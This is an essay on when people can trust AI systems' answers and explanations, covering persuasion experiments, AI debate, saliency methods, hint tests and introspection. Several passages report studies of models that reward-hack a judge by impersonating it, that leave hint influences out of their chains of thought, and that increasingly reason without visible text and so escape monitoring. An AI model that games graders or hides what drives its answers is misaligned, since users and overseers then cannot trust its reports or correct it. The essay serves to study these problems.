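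The strongest human group at the outset was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI about 21 pence more.

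The advantage probably comes from the amount of information. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

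Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The experiments don't show that AI persuades by deceiving people. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. The experiments also don't provide the two percentages needed for a likelihood ratio, because a policy position is not simply true or false and nobody compared success in defending truths with success in defending falsehoods. But they give a novice good reason to ignore speed, fluency and quantity of detail when an AI system argues with her. A system can have all of these whether or not it knows more about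 the question, so Goldman's weaker sign of expertise is close to useless here.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Two models and a judge

A second model arguing the opposite side might expose a persuasive model's errors. Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A judge who knows less than the debaters hears both and decides who is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer and, in many versions, takes the judge's questions.

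*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes uneven results from two 2024 studies. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge had all the information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that, in a 2023 experiment with human judges, many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

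These early successes are only partly relevant to a novice. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand a decisive quotation from it as well as the debaters do, so debate gives her direct justification. But a patient listening to two oncologists may have every document in front of her and still not know what conclusions they support.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) came closer to the novice's position by asking people to judge claims about Covid-19. Some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

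*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. In it, 507 human judges assessed statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read an exchange, and then chose again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single consultant. The study also used weaker AI models as judges.

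| Judge | Procedure | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Debate clearly improved the human judgements, but their 57.6 percent accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the judges were equally accurate whichever statement was true, a verdict for one side multiplies the odds that it is right by about 1.4 (57.6 divided by 42.4). More confident verdicts were better evidence. Among judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, 74 percent were right, so a verdict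 from one of them multiplies the odds by nearly 3.

The consultancy result is worse for anyone who relies on a single adviser. The consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it did each equally often, a score of 48.8 percent means that people accepted false statements about as often as true ones, so the consultant's success in convincing them was no evidence that it was right. The test was artificially hard, however, because the researchers told the model which side to defend. A chatbot normally defends its own answer, which is often correct.

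Elasky and colleagues removed this artificial feature. In their experiment, one model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to check. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said.

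Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the judges were not people. But if the rule holds, it is bad news for a pure novice, because the judges who gained from debate did so by working through the criticisms themselves. That is closer to Goldman's direct justification than to his indirect justification. A patient who cannot check a criticism can only compare how well the experts perform in the debate.

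Debate may be more useful to the novice during a model's training, before she sees an answer. Developers often train models by having another model grade their answers, and a model can learn to get high grades instead of being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained without an opponent learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments in which it impersonated the judge. Its grades went up while its accuracy went down. When the model was trained with an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Training against a judge can therefore produce a model whose high grades are almost no evidence that it is right, and an opponent seems to slow this down.

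### How explanations affect users

Most people who consult a chatbot get both the answer and the explanation from one model. The explanation helps them only if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both equally, they become more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when a long explanation was about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

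Asking a model for a longer explanation may therefore leave a user worse off. Asking an independent source for an objection looks more promising. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument from their debates, the judges did just as well, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. Their paper also cites earlier work in which criticisms written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist. A programmer can check a reported bug by testing the code, while a patient has fewer ways to test an objection to her treatment but can take it to her physician.

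### When greater knowledge makes explaining harder

A source may also fail to explain a correct answer. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which this happens even though both sides are honest, rational and want the explanation to succeed. The model represents the explainer's knowledge as a network of concepts. To explain a new idea, she has to find a concept the listener already has and connect the new idea to it. She doesn't know which concepts they share, so she tries one after another.

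Suppose she has *N* concepts, each linked to all the others, and shares *K* of them with the listener. On average she will need *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts. With 300 concepts and 9 in common, that is 30 attempts. An expert with 3,000 concepts and the same 9 in common would need 300. Each attempt takes time, and unless she was confident at the start that they had much in common, each failure makes another attempt look less worthwhile. At some point it is rational to stop, even though she would eventually have found a shared concept.

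Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision procedures. Second opinions would be a good place to start, since the doctor already understands them, but the engineer starts with the mathematics of training, and the consultation ends before they find common ground.

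The result that greater knowledge makes explaining harder depends on keeping the number of shared concepts fixed. If the expert with 3,000 concepts shared 99 of them with her listener, the expert would again need only 30 attempts. Good teachers also don't search at random, because they have learned where beginners usually get stuck. A language model has read a lot of writing for beginners, so it may share more concepts with a novice than a specialist does. It can also try many approaches quickly, though the listener's time is still limited. In this model of explanation, the listener accepts any chain of ideas that reaches something she knows, so an explanation that succeeds in this sense can connect her knowledge to a falsehood.

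Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems without an explanation, and they recommend that developers build verifiable records of reliability in particular domains. A source can be unreliable even when people have to rely on it. Still, the model gives a novice a reason not to count a failed explanation too heavily against an expert, since a specialist who gives up explaining after twenty minutes may know far more than a rival whose account the patient understood at once.

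## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether 391 is a prime number and adds that she thinks it isn't. The chatbot agrees and points out that 391 is 17 times 23. This is a proof, and she can check it by multiplying. But suppose the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she suggested and only looked for factors afterwards. The proof is still sound, but it isn't why the chatbot gave its answer. If she then says that 397 isn't prime either, the chatbot will agree, even though 397 is prime.

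An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A correct argument shows that the answer is true, whether or not the argument helped produce it. A plausible explanation fits what the hearer already believes. "I agreed because you suggested it" would have been a faithful explanation of the chatbot's answer, although it gives no reason to think 391 has factors.

The student doesn't need a faithful explanation to know about 391, but a patient who can't check her physician's argument uses the explanation mainly as evidence of how the physician thinks. Suppose the physician recommends a drug out of habit, then cites a good clinical trial in its favour. The advice may well be right. But the patient would be wrong to infer that the physician would have recommended something else if the trial had gone badly, so she learns little from the explanation about the physician's advice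 in other cases.

### How well people report their own reasons

Human experts are a less reliable standard of comparison than they seem, because people often sincerely give wrong explanations for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

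In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, such word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements from general ideas about why people do things, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing those causes. Their explanations are right when those ideas happen to fit.

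Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, described an effect now known as choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of these he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent counting suspicions they reported later. Many who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the rejected photograph and so could not have been the reason for their choice.

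These experiments don't show that a specialist's explanations are usually invented. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, and choosing a face requires no training and has no consequences. An oncologist who lowers a dose because of a blood test has followed a rule she learned in words and can restate. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be right about the causes of their behaviour when those causes are both obvious and what people would expect.

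But training doesn't protect experts from influences they would disown. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match some years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a mistaken identification, and asked them to disregard this. Four of the five no longer called the pair a match. Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, and some examiners might have changed their minds without the story. Still, an examiner who explained the new verdict only by the ridges of the print would probably have left out part of what caused it. Experts' explanations are therefore likely to be more faithful about steps they carry out deliberately than about why a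 shadow on a scan first looked suspicious.

### Heat maps and feature scores

A classifier's output, such as "malignant, 0.93", includes no reasons, so engineers use a second program to explain it. For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels are brightest. The simplest kind uses the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score *S* would change relative to a very small change in a pixel's value *x*. The program calculates this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network and sets each pixel's brightness by the size of the result. If the score were 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the derivatives would be 3 and 0.1, so the first pixel would be much brighter.

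In a deep network, the derivative differs for each image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a ruler beside a mole has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making the ruler slightly fainter may not change the score. The ruler will then be dark on the map even though the network relied on it.

Other methods give each input a share of the credit for the output. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which game theorists devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1 for a patient with no symptoms, 0.5 for fever alone, 0.3 for cough alone and 0.9 for both. Adding fever first raises the risk by 0.4, and adding it after cough raises it by 0.6, so fever's share is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives cough 0.3, and the two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's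 output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Both methods can describe how the output varies with the inputs without following what happens inside the network.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. The scrambled network has learned nothing, so a map that depends on learning should change completely. Plain derivative maps did change, but some popular refinements, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same picture as before. These refinements largely traced the edges of objects in the image, which look like sensible places for a network to attend to.

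*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) turns this kind of check into two general criteria. *Explanation method robustness* requires that a single method's explanations for two cases (each an input with its output) differ by less than some limit when the cases are similar enough, and by more than some limit when the cases are different enough. The same conditions apply to whole networks, so a method that gives the same map for a trained and a scrambled network fails. *Explanatory robustness* requires that several methods with the same purpose agree about the same case, and that they do not also agree when the cases are different.

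Popular explanation methods are often unreliable. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. They also cite one in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's prediction stayed the same. In another example, the maps for two very different predictions were nearly identical.

The criteria are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that several methods can agree because they share a flaw, and normally nobody knows the true explanation to check them against. The limits on the distances also depend on the context, so the criteria are of little use until someone sets those limits. Engineers could check the methods more directly by giving a network a known cause for its verdicts. They could train it on photographs in which only the malignant moles have a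 ruler, confirm that its verdicts follow the ruler, and see which methods highlight it.

Doctors can't be relied on to notice an unfaithful map. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend imaginary image classifiers, all described as 97 percent accurate. Each classifier came with a map and a faithfulness score, which was either very high or very low. The score was the share of slightly altered images for which the map roughly predicted what the classifier would do. On chest X-rays, the doctors' recommendations depended on whether the map highlighted the medically relevant region. The students' recommendations tended to follow the score, though not all of the students' results were statistically significant.

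The difference came from knowledge of the subject and had little to do with being a doctor. When the researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies, the students behaved like the doctors with the X-rays. A map that highlights the right part of the lung is reassuring only if the classifier used that part, and a very low score means that the map is little evidence of what the classifier did. So the experts treated plausibility as faithfulness. The novices avoided this mistake because they couldn't judge plausibility and had a score to go by. Patients hardly ever have such a score.

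### The hint test for language models

A language model writes its own explanation, so researchers need a way to find out whether the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. The usual method resembles the stocking experiment, since the researchers introduce an influence themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C.
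3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 30 of them, its rate is 30 percent. Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a few of the 100 answers might have changed even without the hint. A careful study corrects for these cases, since the hint had no influence for the model to report.

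Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two early chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they placed worked examples before the question and arranged the options so that the correct answer was always A. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, a model correctly explained that the phrase refers to the eighteen-yard box and called the sentence plausible. With the pattern, and with "implausible" as option A, it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to another sport. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers and found one that mentioned the bias.

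Later models produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these chains reveal what influenced the answers of two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to use the hints, but its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

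These rates vary a great deal between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer relative of DeepSeek-R1. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Unfaithfulness of this sort is therefore not inevitable in language models. The models least often mentioned hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent of the time) and hints that gave the user's opinion (53.9 percent). A patient who tells a chatbot what she thinks is wrong with her may therefore get an answer influenced by her opinion without being told so.

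Results also depend heavily on whether researchers check the chain of thought or the final answer. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent of them, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A user who reads only the final answer will therefore usually miss an influence that the chain of thought would have revealed.

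This gap doesn't show that models recognise the influence and suppress it, though Young takes it to suggest that they do. A keyword search can detect a reference to the professor's opinion in a chain, but not whether the chain presents that opinion as the reason for the answer. Even more careful methods differ in what they count as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A spread that large makes small differences between models meaningless, but not the difference between 40 and 90 percent.

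Models may also acknowledge some influences more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. When a helpful hint goes unacknowledged, the case resembles that of 391. The answer is right and the argument may be good, but neither shows what the model would have done without the hint.

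A high score on the hint test shows only that a model usually mentions the kinds of influence the researchers planted. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead cut a chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the text probably wasn't needed to produce it. How much the answers depended on the text varied widely by task.

### Reasoning without visible text

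A chain of thought that leaves things out can still help people detect misconduct. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, a reader can catch it even if the rest of the text is misleading. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that others can detect particular features of its conduct, such as an intention to cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the chain could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, also recommends the method but warns that it is imperfect and might be fragile.

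There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be somewhat faithful on hard problems. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so when someone does it on paper, the written steps very likely produced the answer. Likewise, if a model can't solve a problem without writing, its answer must depend at least partly on what it writes. This argument doesn't apply to problems the model can solve without writing anything down.

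The range of such problems is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. One test required models to solve mathematics problems without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

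OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without visible text when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when instructed. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. But developers can't easily avoid the first effect, because better prediction is one of the main things they want from initial training. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

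A model's ability to reason without writing removes one of the better arguments for believing its written reasons, though it doesn't prove them false, since a person who can add in her head may still add on paper. Many questions patients ask would take a doctor much less than 40 minutes to answer, so a question's difficulty gives a patient little assurance that the displayed reasoning produced the answer.

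### Whether models can observe their own states

To explain an answer faithfully, a model needs some access to what produced it. A model could instead repeat the explanations people usually give for such answers, which it learned from human writing, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students drew on common ideas about brands. Researchers have begun to test for such access by changing a model's internal state and asking it to report any change.

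The best-known method is concept injection. A network represents a concept such as bread as a pattern of numbers called activations. Researchers record this pattern, add it to the model's activations while it works on something unrelated, and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The conversation never mentions bread, so the model can't get the correct answer by reading it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes report such changes accurately. Claude Opus 4.1 did so only about 20 percent of the time, even with the most effective settings.

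Another experiment in the same paper resembles the choice blindness studies. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intended. Normally, it answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model therefore seemed to use its earlier state to judge whether the word was intended, which the people with the swapped photographs mostly failed to do. But the reason it gave was invented, because the researchers had supplied the word.

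A correct report is not enough to establish introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the report describes the internal state correctly.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- *Internality*: the model doesn't infer the state from oddities in text it has already written.
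- *Metacognitive representation*: the report comes from a representation of the state itself and doesn't merely translate the state into words.

The last criterion excludes, for example, a model that outputs "bread" only because the injection made that word more likely. The study changed the hidden state while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that the changes affected the reports.

Models may also detect more than they report. In the basic set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), when asked whether a concept had been injected, the model was most likely to answer "no" whether or not one had been, although it could detect the injected concepts. Different prompts greatly improved its reports. A user who asks a model about itself may therefore get a false denial that another wording would have avoided.

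*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. The researchers could also train the model to name the state without error. Yet when they asked an untrained model about it in various ways, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect what a model does, and be available for it to report, without the model mentioning it when asked.

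These experiments show that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to detect artificial changes to their internal states. They do not show that a model can say why it recommended one drug over another, which would involve many states at once, none of them put there by a researcher. For now, a model's statement that it considered the patient's kidney function is weak evidence that it did. Changing the kidney results and asking again would be a better test.

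### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that if people are often wrong about their own reasons, it may be unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines. They worry that regulators overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A judge justifies a sentence by citing the facts she believed and the aims she was pursuing, and nobody asks her to describe the activity of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues consider this kind of explanation sufficient for algorithms too, and often more useful than a description of how the algorithm works internally.

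The experiments on shoppers and photographs support their view of people. None of the shoppers mentioned position, while the models in *Lie to Me* mentioned between 40 and 90 percent of the hints that changed their answers. This comparison is unfair to the shoppers, because the hints were written out in the question, while the position of the stockings probably never struck anyone as a reason. A fairer comparison would give people the same questions and hints.

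It is harder to accept that explanations in terms of facts and aims are enough. Language models produce them easily, and an explanation can be at the right level and still be false. The explanation of the sentence about Wayne Rooney cited a supposed fact about sport and drew a conclusion from it, but the order of the options had produced the answer. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a patient has no use for a list of weights, but she does need the stated reasons to be ones that affected the decision.

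Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for some situations, including some in automated transport. They hold that explaining an algorithm's decisions in terms of beliefs and goals is not always enough, and that people sometimes need to know how the algorithm works. Suppose a self-driving car ignores a stop sign because of a few stickers on it. Telling people that the car "believed" there was no sign doesn't help them prevent the next accident. A human driver's mistakes are easier to anticipate, because other people have similar eyes and brains and know what it is like to be tired or distracted.

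This familiarity is an advantage, but a smaller one than it appears. Someone who knows people well may suspect a doctor of being in a hurry, yet the shoppers did not suspect that position had influenced them, even when asked about it. The stronger argument for expecting more from machines is that researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, with and without a hint, and keep the earlier attempts out of its input. A surgeon who has given an opinion can't give it again as if for the first time. Dror and his colleagues had to wait years before they could show their examiners the same prints again.

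It is therefore reasonable to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than human experts when that means running tests that are practical only on machines. It isn't reasonable to demand complete transparency, which no expert meets, or to accept a physician's account of her own thinking without question. A hospital could reasonably ask a developer how often its model's answer changes when the referring doctor adds a guess, and how often the model's explanation then mentions that guess, even though the hospital probably doesn't have either figure for its own staff.

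## Evaluability of reasoning

The reasons for a claim are evaluable if someone competent can inspect them and judge whether they support it. That person need not be the one deciding whether to believe the claim. A patient who can't judge her oncologist's explanation may still benefit because another oncologist could judge it. Duede gives the example of a physicist who hears from a mathematician that a theorem is true. She isn't expert enough to assess the proof, but she knows that the mathematician is well regarded and wrote the proof, and that other mathematicians have reviewed it, so she has good reason to think it is sound.

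The physicist doesn't need anyone to explain the proof to her, because review has already removed much of the risk of error. Suppose 10 of every 100 proofs submitted to a journal contain a fatal error, and the reviewers catch 7 of these and pass all the sound ones. The journal then prints 93 proofs, 3 of which are wrong, so the risk has fallen from 10 percent to about 3 percent. This works only if specialists read the proofs. If any specialist could check a proof but none has read it, the physicist has a weaker reason to believe it, which is that its author knew a mistake might come to light.

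### Duede's argument about experts

Duede argues that scientists can't be justified in believing a deep network in the way that the physicist is justified in believing the mathematician. His argument has five steps:

1. Belief in an expert's claim is justified only if there are good first-order reasons for it. Other scientists can evaluate these reasons themselves, or they can have higher-order reasons, such as peer review, to think that they exist.
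2. Higher-order reasons are acceptable only where first-order evidence really does support the claims. Duede relies here on Hardwig's point that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence.
3. Even if a deep network has reasons for its outputs, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them.
4. Nobody can therefore tell whether the network's reasons are good, and higher-order reasons for trusting it have nothing to rest on.
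5. So if scientists are justified in relying on the network, it must be in some other way than they are justified in relying on an expert.

In the third step, Duede allows that networks may be the kind of thing that has reasons. He could have denied this, but he thinks that denial is harder to show than it seems, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He also assumes that experts are honest unless there is evidence otherwise, so the argument is entirely about the quality of their reasoning.

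Duede makes two objections to the idea that saliency maps and similar methods reveal a network's reasons. The first is that they only estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, so people must still infer what the network was responding to. Scientists don't have to infer a colleague's reasons from estimates of how she would have answered another question. The second is that nobody knows under what conditions these methods are reliable.

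Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, and calls the opposite view overly pessimistic given what the networks have achieved. But he concludes that this requires a new kind of justification, since the usual reasons for trusting instruments don't apply either. A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation causes an electrical charge in its tube. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, but they could rely on their telescopes because a constant physical process connected the image to the sky. A computer simulation depends instead on mathematical principles, and scientists know what these are and when they apply. A deep network's output depends on a procedure that no one designed and whose principles no one knows.

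The contrast with telescopes is less clear than Duede suggests, because a scanner connected to a network also forms a physical chain from the tumour to the score. The more important difference is that a lens bends the light of every star in the same way, so a few tests show a lot about it. A network that is right about one kind of image may be wrong about another that looks much the same. Duede proposes a new basis for relying on networks, which is to study them as scientists study other things they don't understand, by observation and experiment. He considers the existing techniques fragile but promising.

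### Who has to have the evidence

Hardwig required only that someone at the end of the chain have the evidence, not that others be able to evaluate it. Suppose a midwife hears an irregular fetal heartbeat that returns to normal before a doctor arrives. Nobody else can inspect what she heard, but the doctor could reasonably believe her. Duede's third step shows that a network fails a stricter test than Hardwig's.

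It is unclear whether a network passes even Hardwig's test. For Hardwig, an expert on a question is someone who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry into it, whether or not her views are true, and a layperson needs evidence that she has done so. Training a network on a million scans is something like an inquiry, but it leaves the evidence divided. The developers have the scans and labels but can't say how they bear on a new patient. The network's answer depends on all of them, but the network stores only the weights they produced. The evidence was also divided in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, but each part presumably had someone who could say what it showed.

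The fourth step is open to a different objection, since people often infer from someone's success that she has good reasons. Philosophers of science have long argued that the predictive success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* concludes that if this argument is sound, so is a version for AI systems. The best explanation of a network's remarkable predictions may be that it accurately represents important aspects of the world. If so, its success is a higher-order reason to think its first-order reasons are good, even though nobody has read them.

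This inference goes further than the brute induction that Duede rejects, because it explains the past successes by a cause that should continue to operate. But the successes could have other causes. A network that recognises malignant moles by the rulers beside them also predicts well, and its success is no miracle. The inference is strong only when testers have ruled out such shortcuts. Even then, it gives more support to the general claim that the network has learned something true about moles than to the claim that it has judged a particular mole correctly.

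### Experts who cannot say how they know

If we trusted experts only when others could evaluate their reasons, we would exclude some excellent human judgement. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers then questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to create a training programme.

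Before these interviews, a doctor on the ward could not have evaluated the nurses' reasons, but he would have been foolish to ignore their warnings. Evaluating the reasons might even have misled him. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who knew only the adult signs might have rejected them. Evaluators can judge reasons only by what they already know, which is a serious limitation when a network is meant to find patterns that experts have missed.

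Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied its successes. Klein's best-known subjects were commanders at fires, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. The two psychologists expected to disagree about when to trust such judgements, but they settled on two conditions:

- *A regular environment.* The cues available to the expert must be reliably connected to what happens next or to which action will work.
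- *An opportunity to learn.* The expert must have had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

The first condition can hold even when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can make the best moves and still lose, but those moves reliably improve her chances. The online chapter *Expertise* gives the stock market as an example of an environment that fails the condition, because prices should already reflect any public information that could help predict them. The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

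An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the conditions hold. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

Other people can evaluate these conditions when an expert can't state her reasons. A hospital manager who knows how a nurse learned her skill can judge whether the nurse's hunches deserve attention. This might also work for a neural network, since its developers know a lot about how they trained it.

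In some respects, training provides better conditions for learning than any human career. A diagnostic network can learn from a million scans, with an exact measure of its error after each one. A trained classifier is also normally consistent, unlike people. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same judgement for the same test results.

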